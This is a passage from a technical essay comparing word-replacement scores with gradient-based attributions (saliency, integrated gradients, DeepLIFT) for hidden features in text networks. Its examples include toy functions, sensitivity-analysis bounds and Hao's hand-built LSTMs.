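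Their remedy is to include texts with missing words in the training data. On six datasets, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing words. This remedy is of little use for understanding a feature in an existing network, because further training changes the weights and may change the feature too.

Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing words from the input to ordinary classifiers. They removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the words at random and treated a loss of accuracy as a sign that the altered text was unfamiliar. Mask tokens and blocking the network's attention to the removed words both did well. Zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens. Substitutes from a language model were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, even though they should give the most natural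 text. This is probably because a language model with few words to go on can easily write a fluent review with the opposite opinion. The classifier then labels the new text correctly but is marked wrong against the old label. The test therefore provides little evidence about replacing one word at a time.

Unnatural text may do little damage when only one word is changed. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) deleted one token per text in three tasks, and accuracy fell by 1.1 to 4.9 points. When they deleted about half the tokens, it fell by 16 to 26 points. But accuracy is a coarse measure, because a hidden feature may change a lot while the final label stays the same.

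### What plausible substitutes hide

Substitutes from a language model avoid most of the strangeness, but they introduce a different error. The model sees the rest of the sentence and may well propose the original word again, in which case D is zero. If it does so with probability p, then

mean absolute deviation = (1 − p) × (mean absolute deviation over all other words)

A predictable word therefore gets a low score even if the feature depends on it completely. Pham and colleagues give the example "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff." With "hot" hidden, BERT restores it with a probability of 0.9997, so the mean absolute deviation for "hot" is at most 0.0003 times the largest change any substitute could cause. In their experiments, the score for "hot" stayed near zero even when they randomised the classifier's final layer.

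This problem is common. In the three datasets Pham and colleagues used, BERT guessed the hidden word correctly 49 to 65 percent of the time. Leaving out the original word and rescaling the other probabilities would remove the factor 1 − p, but Pham and colleagues object that when p is close to 1, only implausible words remain, so the text becomes unnatural again. Rescaling also would not help with synonyms such as "never" for "not", which are different tokens but have the same effect on a negation feature.

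Harbecke, by contrast, argues that a predictable word should score near zero because it adds almost no information to its context. This is a defensible way to measure what a word adds to the rest of the sentence, but it doesn't show whether a feature depends on that word. If a negation neuron's value depended entirely on "not", the word would still get a tiny score in any sentence where it was easy to guess, and a researcher looking for the neuron's inputs would miss the only one.

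Substitutes can also be too well formed for the task. Harbecke looked at a classifier that judges whether sentences are grammatical. The language model seldom broke correct sentences but often repaired faulty ones, for example by turning "The person confessed responsible." into "The person was responsible." The average word score was 0.275 in the faulty sentences and 0.038 in the correct ones, while deletion had the opposite bias.

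Evidence that plausible substitutes give better scores is weak. Kim and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring words of 700 film reviews with BERT's proposals and measured how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. It fell fastest when they ranked the words by their own method. But Pham and colleagues showed that this test is biased, because it removes words in the same way as the method it evaluates. When they deleted the top words instead, scores based on deletion did better. They then used tests that avoid this bias, such as retraining the classifier on texts without the top-scoring words, and found no evidence that BERT's substitutes improved on deletion. Plausible substitutes did help in the retraining tests with a method that removes about half the words at once, which damages the text much more.

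After BERT was given extra training on film reviews, its substitutes lowered the score of "film" from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321. Kim and colleagues credit this improvement to the better language model, because neither word should affect the sentiment. But the drop may have the same cause as the "hot air balloons" problem. The extra training also makes BERT better at predicting "film" and "movie", and that alone would lower both scores.

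It makes sense to compute a hidden feature's deviation with both a constant, such as a padding token, and a language model, such as BERT, and to report how often the model restored the original word. If "not" scores high with padding but low with BERT, and BERT mostly restored it or proposed equivalent words, this suggests that the BERT score is low because the word was easy to predict. If BERT mostly proposed other kinds of words and the feature still barely changed, the padding token itself more likely caused the high score.

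### Sampling error and the number of runs

With random substitutes, the score varies from one set of draws to the next. The standard error of the signed mean is OLM-S/√k for k independent draws. For "not" in the toy sentence, this is 0.045 with 100 draws, the number Harbecke used. An error of that size is easily small enough to separate "not", at 0.691, from "really", whose score cannot exceed 0.1, but too large to rank two words whose true scores are 0.69 and 0.65. Halving the error takes four times as many draws, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 2,000.

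A researcher can avoid random draws by running the network once for each candidate word and weighting the results by the language model's probabilities. Kim and colleagues skipped most of these runs by leaving out the unlikely candidates among BERT's 30,522 tokens, and compared the resulting scores with those from the full vocabulary.

| Candidates included | Average runs per word | Correlation with full calculation |
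|---|---|---|
| Probability above 0.00001 | 791 | 0.9999 |
| Probability above 0.0001 | 171 | 0.9988 |
| Probability above 0.001 | 33 | 0.9928 |
| The 100 most likely | 100 | 0.9823 |

A probability threshold works better than a fixed number of candidates because some gaps have one obvious filler and others have hundreds of plausible ones. Pham and colleagues used only the ten most likely tokens, which covered 81 to 92 percent of the probability on average, and reached the same conclusions as with a threshold of 0.00001. Skipping candidates can still matter when a feature responds strongly to a rare word, since that word may account for much of the squared deviation. At 33 runs per word, a 20-word sentence needs about 660 runs, compared with 21 for a constant replacement.

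A chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt, so a changed answer after a replacement may be due to chance. Rauba and colleagues therefore collect several answers to both the original and the altered prompt. They count a token as important only if answers to the two prompts differ from each other more than answers to the original prompt differ among themselves. A hidden feature normally has the same value every time the network reads the same text, apart from small rounding differences, so the sampling error in its expected output deviation comes only from the choice of substitutes.

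## When the slope predicts a replacement and when it does not

If a feature is linear in a word's embedding, the slope predicts the effect of any replacement exactly. Write

h = w·xᵢ + c

where w is a vector of slopes and c collects everything that doesn't depend on word i. Putting a substitute r in the word's place changes only the first term, so the change D (the original value minus the new one) is

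D = w·(xᵢ − r)

This is the gradient times the input difference, and it holds however far apart the two embeddings are.

The slope can predict each single replacement exactly even when the feature isn't linear in all the words together. For example, if h = x₁x₂ and both inputs are 1, each slope is 1, and setting either input to zero lowers h by exactly 1. Setting both to zero also lowers h by 1, but the two predictions add up to 2. Ancona and colleagues proved that the scores can predict the effect of removing every possible set of inputs only if the model behaves linearly. In that case, gradient × input, integrated gradients and replacement with zero all give the same scores.

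They also found a text classifier that comes close to this. They removed random sets of inputs, of many sizes, from film reviews and compared the summed scores with the actual change in output. For a very shallow feed-forward network, all the methods agreed, and the correlation was at its maximum for almost every set size. In effect, each word contributed the same amount regardless of context.

### Why slopes can misrank words even in the linear case

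An accurate slope doesn't make saliency an accurate ranking. In the linear case,

|D| = ‖w‖ × ‖xᵢ − r‖ × |cos θ|

where θ is the angle between the gradient and the input difference. Saliency is only the first factor. Suppose one word has a saliency of 3 and a substitute 0.4 away, and another has a saliency of 2 and a substitute 1 away, both along the gradient. The replacements change the feature by 1.2 and 2, so the word with the lower saliency has the larger effect.

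The rankings must agree if the substitutes are equally spread out for every word. Let the difference xᵢ − r be equally likely to point in any direction, with the same root-mean-square length ℓ for each word, and let the embeddings have d dimensions. Then

root-mean-square deviation = ‖w‖ × ℓ/√d

and ℓ/√d is the same for all the words. Real text is unlikely to meet this condition. Only a few words can plausibly replace "the" in most sentences, but hundreds may be able to replace a noun.

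Some slopes in real networks accurately predict the effects of large changes. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on eight worked solutions to maths problems. The experiment shrank the model's internal vector at one token and one layer by a given fraction, then measured the drop in the log-probability of the answer. If the model were linear, shrinking the vector by half would produce half the drop that the gradient predicts for removing it. Among the quarter of token-layer pairs with the largest effects, the median drop was within about 10 percent of the linear prediction. Individual pairs may have been much further off, and the experiment measured the effect on the final answer, not on a hidden feature.

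### Curvature

When the feature is curved, the gradient estimate has an error. Taylor's theorem supplies the next term:

D ≈ g·(xᵢ − r) − ½(xᵢ − r)ᵀH(xᵢ − r)

Here g is the gradient at the actual word and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The second term measures how much the slope changes between the word and its substitute. Take h = x² at x = 1, with 0 as the substitute. The slope predicts a change of 2, and the curvature term subtracts 1, giving the correct value of 1.

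If several words change at once, the Hessian also contains interactions between them. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) separates these interactions from each input's own curvature and splits each one equally between the two inputs. If only one word is replaced, its interactions with the others drop out.

Curvature also affects the signed and root-mean-square deviations differently. Suppose h = x², the actual value is 1, and the substitutes are 0.9 and 1.1 with equal probability. The changes are 0.19 and −0.21. Their signed mean is −0.01, which comes entirely from curvature because the slope's effects cancel. The root-mean-square deviation is 0.20, which is the slope times the distance.

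The error has a limit. If the slope changes at a rate of at most L along the line from the word to the substitute, the gradient estimate is wrong by at most

½ × L × ‖xᵢ − r‖²

Halving the distance cuts this error limit to a quarter, so a gradient should predict the nearest-neighbour replacements of Rauba and colleagues better than swaps for distant words. If two words' estimates differ in size by more than the sum of their error limits, the word with the larger estimate must also have the larger actual change.

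No such guarantee exists for the toy feature, σ(10n − 5) + 0.1s. The limit for the negation is 4.8, although its contribution to the feature can never exceed 1. Adding more Taylor terms doesn't solve the problem either:

| Terms included | Predicted change when n goes from 1 to 0 |
|---|---|
| Slope only | 0.066 |
| Slope and curvature | 0.394 |
| First three terms | 1.458 |
| First four terms | 3.973 |
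| Exact change | 0.987 |

The first two terms of the series are enough to rank "not" above "really", whose effect is 0.1, but they still underestimate the effect of "not" by 60 percent. Adding later terms makes the estimate too high. Around n = 1, the series converges only when n changes by less than about 0.59, and removing the negation changes n by 1.

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. A network built only from ReLUs and weighted sums computes a function made of linear pieces that meet at kinks. Its second derivatives are zero on each piece and don't exist at the kinks, so the Hessian can't be used to predict whether a replacement will cross a kink.

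Researchers have nevertheless found useful second-order terms in image classifiers with such units, because the loss function is curved. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) proves that this curvature changes the explanation little when the predicted class has a probability near 1 and there are many classes. At low confidence, explanations with and without the second-order terms could differ significantly. A hidden feature comes before the loss, so it doesn't have this curvature, but in a transformer it is still curved by attention and normalisation.

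The exact change is the input difference times the average gradient along the line from r to xᵢ, which is what integrated gradients computes when only one word changes. On a small digit classifier with S-shaped units, Ancona and colleagues found that gradient × input matched the effect of replacement better than the other gradient methods, which suggests that the slope at the input was close to the average. On a large image classifier, the gradient methods often got even the sign of an input's effect wrong.

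### Saturation

Saturation makes the slope at the word smaller than the average slope, as it does for the negation in the toy feature. Changing the weight of 10 to k, and keeping the S-curve centred halfway between the two values of n, shows how the gap grows:

| Weight k | Slope at n = 1 | Change when n goes from 1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.393 | 0.462 |
| 5 | 0.351 | 0.848 |
| 10 | 0.066 | 0.987 |
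| 20 | 0.0009 | 0.9999 |

As the feature gets better at separating sentences with and without a negation, the saliency of "not" falls. It drops below the saliency of "really", which is 0.1, at a weight of about 9. So further training could make a negation detector more reliable while lowering the negation word's saliency rank.

The slope can also be exactly zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe a small network with two inputs, both at −1, whose output is 0.1. When both inputs are zero, the output is 0.5. The inputs account for the whole difference, but at −1 the ReLU between them and the output is inactive, so both slopes are zero. These formulas reproduce the example:

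y = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ + 2)

output = 0.1 + 0.2y

With x₁ = x₂ = −1, the sum inside the ReLU is −1, so y is 0 and stays 0 if either input changes slightly. Setting x₂ to zero raises the sum to 1 and the output to 0.3. Setting x₁ to zero raises the sum only to 0, which leaves the output at 0.1. In this version, replacing an input with zero therefore detects the influence of x₂ but not of x₁.

The same thing happens whenever the hidden feature is itself an inactive ReLU. Every word in the text then has a saliency of zero, including a word that is keeping the neuron off. Replacing that word could switch the neuron on.

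Shrikumar and colleagues point out that the gates in an LSTM have almost no slope at high or low inputs, even though such inputs can matter a great deal. Attention that falls almost entirely on one token has a similar problem. Their method, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. It replaces the local slope of each S-curve or ReLU with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input.

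One test of DeepLIFT used a network that reads DNA sequences 200 letters long. The positive sequences contained two short patterns, GATA and CAGATG, while the negative ones contained only one of them. DeepLIFT highlighted both patterns, whereas gradient × input missed GATA. The network must have used both if it learned the intended rule, although the test didn't include replacing the letters to confirm this. But Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT failed to give meaningful results for LSTMs, where gates multiply activations together.

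Saturation can also make one-word replacement miss words that matter. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. When both inputs are 1, both slopes are zero. Setting either input to zero leaves the sum at 1, so the output doesn't change. Setting both to zero lowers the output to 0. A feature that detects whether a sentence contains any negation could behave this way when the sentence has two. Neither measure would show that either negation matters, and a researcher would have to replace both words at once to see their effect.

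### Steep slopes that no plausible word uses

Saliency can also be too high because no plausible substitute lies far along the steep direction. Suppose the feature has a slope of 5 for one word, but all the plausible substitutes lie 0.01 away, so each replacement changes the feature by 0.05. For another word, the slope is 1 and the substitutes lie 1 away, so each replacement changes the feature by 1. The first word's saliency is five times as high, even though replacing the second word changes the feature twenty times as much. This can happen when the feature is linear in both words, so a curvature term wouldn't help.

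Much of a word's saliency can come from parts of the gradient that are irrelevant to its plausible substitutes. If a word has ten plausible substitutes and the embeddings have 768 dimensions, the differences between the word and its substitutes span at most ten dimensions. Saliency is the norm of the whole gradient, so it includes the part perpendicular to those differences, which doesn't affect any of the ten estimated changes. For a gradient in a random direction, only about 1.3 percent of its squared length would fall within those ten dimensions. Trained networks don't have random gradients, so the actual share may differ.

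The values of a feature on real text don't determine its slopes. Adding 0.1 × sin(2πn) to the toy feature doesn't change its value on any sentence, because the term is zero at both n = 0 and n = 1. Replacing one word with another therefore has the same effect as before. But the slope in n at n = 1 rises from 0.066 to 0.695, and saliency now ranks "not" above "really". Subtracting 0.0106 × sin(2πn) instead would reduce the slope to about zero.

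*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) describes a general version of this problem. Real inputs usually occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs, and the paper treats that part as a smooth surface. For any classifier, there is another that gives the same outputs everywhere on the surface but may have different slopes in directions that lead off it. The paper proposes keeping only the part of the gradient that runs along the surface. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) tests whether gradients explain images better when they point along the surface.

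A vocabulary is a set of separate points, not a smooth surface. The nearest equivalent is the token-swap estimate, which uses only the part of the gradient that lies along the direction from the substitute to the word. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) applies it to a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers during training. The estimate accounts for the size and direction of the replacement, but saturation or a threshold can still make it wrong.

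### Thresholds

A unit that has just switched on can have a steep slope and almost no activation. Shrikumar and colleagues use a ReLU with a threshold of 10, so that h = max(0, x − 10):

| x | h | Slope | Gradient × input | Change in h when x becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 10.01 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 10 | 1 | 20 | 10 |

At x = 10.01, gradient × input overestimates the change by a factor of about a thousand, because it extends the slope at that point down to zero, although the line is flat below 10. Saturation instead causes an underestimate, because the steep part lies away from the actual input.

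Just below the threshold, the slope is zero, so it misses increases in the feature. At x = 9.99, a substitute that brings x to 11 raises the feature to 1. A small change elsewhere in the sentence could push the unit across the threshold and switch a word's saliency from zero to its full value, while hardly changing the effect of replacing that word with zero.

Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input smooths the jump. If the noise falls equally on both sides of the threshold, the average slope at x = 10 is one half, so gradient × input would be 5, although h is 0 there. To correct this, the noise would have to change the input by about as much as the replacement does. Some sparse autoencoders have a cut-off built into their features, which creates the same difficulty.

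### A bound from sensitivity analysis

Engineers face a similar choice when they study computer models of floods or structures. They want to know which uncertain inputs affect a prediction, and slopes are cheaper to compute than repeated runs with new values. In their field, sensitivity analysis, a standard measure of influence is the total Sobol index:

total Sobol index of input i = E[Var(h | all inputs except i)] / Var(h)

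The numerator is the variance of h when input i varies and all the other inputs are held fixed, averaged over the values of those other inputs. The index is the share of the output's variance that involves input i, alone or through interactions.

Suppose n and s in the toy feature are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The variance due to the negation is 0.987²/4, or 0.243, and the variance due to the intensifier is 0.1²/4, or 0.0025. Their total Sobol indices are 0.99 and 0.01.

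The numerator of the total Sobol index is closely related to expected output deviation. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014) gives a formula that makes it half the mean squared change in h from redrawing input i. The half appears because the squared difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is, on average, twice the variance. Averaging the squared form of expected output deviation over many texts and halving it therefore gives this numerator, provided that the substitutes follow the same distribution as the original words.

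Slopes can put an upper limit on this variance. For suitable continuous and independent inputs, the Poincaré inequality gives

E[Var(h | all inputs except i)] ≤ C × E[(∂h/∂xᵢ)²]

The constant C depends only on the distribution of input i. It is 1 for a standard normal input and 1/π² for an input spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The idea behind the inequality is that a function can't vary much if its slope is small nearly everywhere.

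If n could take any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability, the toy feature would satisfy the bound. The average squared slope would be 1.67, so the bound would be 1.67/π², or 0.169, and the variance due to n would be 0.151.

The bound is mainly useful for ruling out unimportant inputs. In *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2018) suggest, for example, ignoring an input when the bound on its total Sobol index is below 5 percent. The backward calculation that gives saliency can find all the derivatives at a point, and according to Kucherenko and Iooss, this takes at most four to six times as much computation as one run of the model.

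A high average slope doesn't prove that an input matters, however. Consider

h = 0.1 × sin(20πx₁) + x₂

with both inputs uniform between 0 and 1. The average squared slope is 19.7 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, but x₁ accounts for a variance of only 0.005, compared with 0.083 for x₂. The ripple is steep but never moves the output far. Kucherenko and Iooss warn that the two rankings can be very different for highly nonlinear models. They can also agree when the bounds are loose. In one test function with eight inputs, the bounds were almost five times the true indices, yet they put the inputs in the correct order.

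Kucherenko and Iooss show that if the size of the slope stays between a and b across the whole range from 0 to 1, the variance due to a uniform input lies between a²/12 and b²/12. The order is therefore guaranteed under a stronger condition: if the smallest slope of one input exceeds the largest slope of another, the first must have the larger total Sobol index. Neither input in the toy feature meets this condition, because the slope for the negation ranges from 0.066 to 2.5, which includes the intensifier's constant slope of 0.1.

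### Why the bound fails for words

The Poincaré bound depends on slopes across the whole distribution, whereas saliency uses only the slope at one text. If n is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the toy feature's average squared slope is nearly 380 times its squared slope at n = 1.

Averaging squared saliency over a large corpus does not reliably solve this, because the words in a sentence are not independent. Heredia (2026), in *On Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Multivariate Liouville Distributions*, describes a version of the bound for vector inputs such as embeddings. Its simplest form uses the average squared length of the gradient, which is the average squared saliency. This version requires the vectors to be independent of one another. *Derivative based global sensitivity analysis and its entropic link* (2023) explains that independence is necessary because the bound relies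 on splitting the output's variance among the inputs.

A more basic obstacle would remain even if the words were independent. Heredia's version requires each vector to have a positive probability density throughout a connected region. Word embeddings are isolated points with gaps between them, and a feature can do all its changing in the gaps. For example, take

f(n) = 3n² − 2n³

The function f(n) = 3n² − 2n³ is 0 at n = 0 and 1 at n = 1, and its slope, 6n(1 − n), is zero at both points. If n is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the variance of f is 1/4 and its average squared slope is 0. Bounding the variance by C times the average squared slope would require 1/4 ≤ C × 0, which is false for every constant C.

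The same argument works for a full vocabulary. A smooth function can be constant in a small ball around each of 50,000 embeddings and have a different value in every ball. Every word then has zero saliency, although every replacement changes the feature. The inputs don't have to be isolated points. Roustant and colleagues give the example of an input distributed uniformly over the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, with a function that equals 0 on the lower interval and 1 on the upper one. The function changes only between 1 and 2, where the input never falls.

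A trained network can violate the bound without being this extreme. When n is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, the toy feature's average squared slope is 0.0044, but its variance due to n is 0.243. For the bound to hold, the constant would have to be at least 55, and a steeper S-curve would require a larger one.

*On One Dimensional Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Heredia, Joulin and Roustant, 2024) extends the method to some distributions for which the ordinary inequality fails, such as those with heavy tails, by multiplying the squared slope by a weight that depends on the input's value. This can't fix the failure for isolated words, because a slope of zero contributes nothing whatever its weight.

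A valid bound for words has to include the slopes in the gaps:

D² ≤ ‖xᵢ − r‖² × (average of ‖∂h/∂xᵢ‖² along the line from r to xᵢ)

For the negation in the toy feature, this gives 0.973 ≤ 1.67, which is correct. But running the network once with the substitute in place gives D exactly, and takes less computation than estimating that average or computing integrated gradients.

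## Recurrent networks whose workings are known

When saliency and replacement rank words differently for a trained network, researchers rarely know which words the feature depends on. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, avoided this problem by setting the weights of four small LSTMs by hand. All four solve their tasks without error, and one can tell from their construction which symbols matter in any string. Hao used them to test five ways of scoring symbols, including saliency, gradient × input, integrated gradients and replacement with a zero vector.

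The inputs are strings of letters or brackets. Each symbol has a one-hot vector instead of a learned embedding. Hao computes a symbol's saliency by adding the signed slopes for the entries of its vector, rather than taking their norm.

### How an LSTM updates its memory

An LSTM keeps two vectors as it reads: a memory c and a hidden state h. At step t it updates them as follows:

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

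hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The sign ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The network computes g, the new content, from the current symbol and the previous hidden state. The other three vectors are gates with entries between 0 and 1. The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory stays, the input gate i sets how much of the new content enters, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory passes into h.

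A logistic function produces each gate value. In two of the networks, Hao gives this function inputs near 50 or −50, so the gates are almost exactly 1 or 0.

### A network that counts

The first network reads strings of a's and b's and classifies them by whether the a's outnumber the b's. It has one hidden unit, and all its gates stay at about 1. Each a adds 0.462 to the memory c and each b subtracts 0.462, so c tracks how many more a's than b's have appeared so far. The score for "more a's" is h = tanh(c), so the number being explained is a single hidden feature.

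Every symbol moves the count by the same amount, so Hao expected scores of roughly equal size, positive for a and negative for b. For the string aaabb, the weights give these scores:

| Symbol | Replacement with zero | Summed saliency | Norm of the gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each a | 0.432 | 0 | 0.452 | 0.320 | 0.432 |
| Each b | −0.296 | 0 | 0.452 | −0.320 | −0.432 |

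Replacement gives the correct signs but a smaller score for b than for a, because removing an a takes the count from one to zero, while removing a b takes it from one to two, where tanh is flatter. Hao found that whenever the two letters are unequal in number, the rarer one gets the smaller score.

Summed saliency is zero for every symbol in every string. Raising the a-entry of a symbol's vector raises h at a rate of 0.320, and raising the b-entry lowers it at the same rate, so the two slopes cancel. The failure comes from summing the gradient, since the norm of the same gradient is 0.452 for all five symbols. The norm correctly shows that the symbols matter equally, but it can't show that a and b change h in opposite directions.

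### A network that matches brackets

The second network reads the beginning of a bracketed expression and predicts which closing bracket must come next. After "[(", for example, it should predict ")". The network stores the unclosed brackets as a stack, a list whose most recent item is called the top. Only the top determines the prediction, so Hao expected the last unclosed bracket to get the largest score.

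All the gradient methods gave every bracket a score of zero. To put a bracket on top of the stack, the network multiplies the bracket's code by a very large constant and applies tanh, so the result is almost exactly 1 or −1 and the slope is practically zero. This saturation affected even integrated gradients. Computed exactly, its scores couldn't all be zero, because they must add up to the change in the prediction score from an all-zero input, which is about 0.76 when a closing bracket is due. The steep part of the curve lies very close to the all-zero input, and the points sampled between that input and the real one presumably missed it.

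Replacing each bracket with a zero vector identified the matching bracket only some of the time. In one of Hao's examples it missed the bracket, and in two others it highlighted a different one. The equations suggest that this happens because a zero vector is not an opening bracket, so the network refreshes the top of the stack from the item below, as it does after a closing bracket. Replacing the last bracket in "[[(" puts "[" on top and reverses the score for ")", but in "(((" it puts another "(" on top and the score stays the same.

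Deleting the last bracket from "(((" leaves "((", which also needs ")" next. The network used the last bracket but would have given the same answer without it, so this second result isn't simply an error.

Only layer-wise relevance propagation identified the matching bracket whenever there was one. This method starts from the output score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn. In the counting network, however, it gave zero relevance to any opening stretch with equal numbers of a's and b's.

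### Two networks for the same task

The last two networks do the same task in different ways. They take strings of a, b, c and d and output "true" if the string contains ab, bc, cd or dc, with or without other symbols between the two letters. For example, they output "true" for aacb because a b comes after an a, and the c between them makes no difference.

One network uses seven counters. Four count the letters, and three count the b's, c's and d's that complete a pair with an earlier letter. The input gate for "b after a" opens only if the network has already read an a. The score for "true" is the sum of tanh over the last three counters. With the weights Hao gives, the symbols of aacb get these scores:

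| Symbol | Summed saliency | Replacement with zero | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| First a | 0 | 0.008 | 0.13 |
| Second a | 0.49 | 0.008 | 0.13 |
| c | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1.00 | 0.540 | 0.27 |

Saliency ranks the irrelevant c above both a's. The c's vector has an entry for b, and raising that entry slightly has the same effect as adding a small amount of b after the a's, which increases the pair counter. Over two thirds of b's saliency comes from its entry for d in a similar way, because a d in that position would form cd with the c before it. These slopes are correct, but they measure the effect of adding symbols that aren't in the string.

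Gradient × input leaves out the entries for absent symbols, so it gives c a score of zero. It also gives both a's a score of zero, because two a's fully open the gate for the pair counter, and making one a slightly weaker would leave it open.

Hao also varied the constant that sets how much each symbol adds to a counter. At three of the settings, 8, 16 and 64, the amounts added differ by less than 0.001 and the networks give identical answers. Yet their integrated gradients for the string accb differ noticeably, while gradient × input is zero throughout at all three. Replacing the only a in accb removes nearly all of the score at every setting, as it should.

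The other network simulates a finite-state automaton, a machine that is in one of a fixed set of states and moves to a new one after each symbol. Its hidden vector has one entry for each combination of state and latest symbol. The forget gate clears the memory at every step, so the previous state affects the next one only through the input gates. These gates are almost exactly 0 or 1, where their slopes are almost zero, so the derivative with respect to every symbol but the last is also almost zero. Saliency and gradient × input therefore mark only the last symbol, although the answer may depend on a symbol near the start.

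Replacement has a different problem in this network. Replacing a symbol with a zero vector sets the hidden vector to zero, which is how the network represents the automaton's starting state. This also erases everything before the symbol, so the score measures whether the symbols after it, read on their own, would get a different answer from the whole string.

For aacb, replacing the first a leaves acb, which is still true, so the first a scores zero. Replacing the second a leaves cb, which is false. Replacing c leaves only b, which is also false, so the irrelevant c scores as high as the second a. This happens even though the string is ordinary and the network makes no mistakes, because zero isn't an empty input here. Someone who didn't know the weights couldn't tell this from the scores.

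### A deletion test

Hao then compared the methods on 100 random strings that the networks classify as true. The test deletes the highest-scoring symbol, recomputes the scores and repeats until the string contains none of the four pairs. The result is the share of the string removed, so lower is better.

| Order of deletion | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |
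| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Replacement with zero | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Random | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Saliency | 97.8% | 96.0% |

Deleting a letter always leaves another valid string, so this test avoids the usual objection that deletion produces unnatural text. It still favours scores based on deletion, a bias that Pham and colleagues identified. That makes the result for integrated gradients on the counter network more convincing, since it beat replacement on a test that closely resembles replacement. The string aacb shows the likely reason, as integrated gradients credits both a's and replacement credits neither.

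Replacement's good result on the automaton network should be read more cautiously, because a zero vector there removes far more than one symbol. Its scores are still useful, since the earliest symbol it marks is always the first letter of a pair. The string contains a pair from that symbol onwards, but not after it. Saliency marks only the last symbol, so the test works backwards from the end and has to delete nearly everything.

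Saliency came last or nearly last on both networks. This is partly due to Hao's signed sum, but on the automaton network reducing the vector another way would not help, because the slopes for all the earlier symbols are practically zero.

### When either input is enough

Either a in aacb is enough to form a pair with b, so replacing one lowers the counter network's score only from 0.540 to 0.533, a difference Hao reports as zero. Replacing both lowers the score to zero.

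Two functions used earlier isolate the problem. The capped sum, min(1, x + y), behaves like "x or y", and the product xy behaves like "x and y". Let both inputs be 1, and let 0 stand for a removed input:

| Test | min(1, x + y) | xy |
|---|---|---|
| Slope in each input | 0 | 1 |
| Fall when one input becomes 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fall when both become 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients for each input, from (0, 0) | ½ | ½ |
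| Rise when one input returns to 1 from (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |

For the capped sum, saliency and single replacement each give both inputs a score of zero, so agreement between the measures doesn't prove that they have found the inputs that matter. The first a in aacb is a similar but less exact case, because its saliency is zero and replacing it has almost no effect.

Integrated gradients gives each input a score of ½ for both "or" and "and". On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slope of min(1, x + y) in x is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, which averages ½. The slope of xy in x rises steadily from 0 to 1, which also averages ½. A reader therefore can't tell from the scores whether removing one input would change the output from 1 to 0 or leave it at 1. Each input's Shapley value, which is its effect averaged over every order in which the inputs could be restored, is also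 ½ for both functions. Shrikumar and colleagues note that DeepLIFT can serve as a fast approximation of Shapley values.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this well-known problem in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and it shatters. If only one of them had thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so by a simple counterfactual test neither rock broke it. Replacement applies the same test to words. It correctly shows that a redundant word wasn't necessary, but that doesn't mean the feature ignores the word.

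One remedy is to replace several words together, but the number of combinations grows very quickly with sentence length. A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs and over a million possible sets. As a compromise, Mueller suggests greedy search, in which a researcher removes one component, rescores the others and repeats. With min(1, x + y), removing x has no effect, but then removing y reduces the output to 0.

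Starting from altered text and restoring parts of the original takes less computation. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies how to find the set of connections that a language model uses for a task. It compares removing connections from the original run with restoring them in a run on altered text. Removal finds every input to an "and" but may find only some of the inputs to an "or", while restoration does the reverse. Both find inputs that add up. Gradient estimates of removal find none of the inputs to an "or", which matches the zero slope in the table. Combining removal and restoration works because restoring one input from (0, 0) has an effect for "or" and none for "and", as the last row of the table shows.

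Restoration for words starts with a sentence in which every word has been replaced by a neutral substitute, then puts back one original word at a time. The context is even more artificial than in single replacement, so restoration is better as a check for redundancy than as a general measure.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a related point about explanations that name only part of a network. In its example, two internal nodes each copy the same input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. An explanation that keeps only the first node predicts every output correctly, and so does one that keeps only the second. The two explanations are equally small, so asking for the smallest doesn't settle the matter. Setting one node to 1 while the input is 0 does, because the output then becomes 1, which an explanation without that node can't predict.

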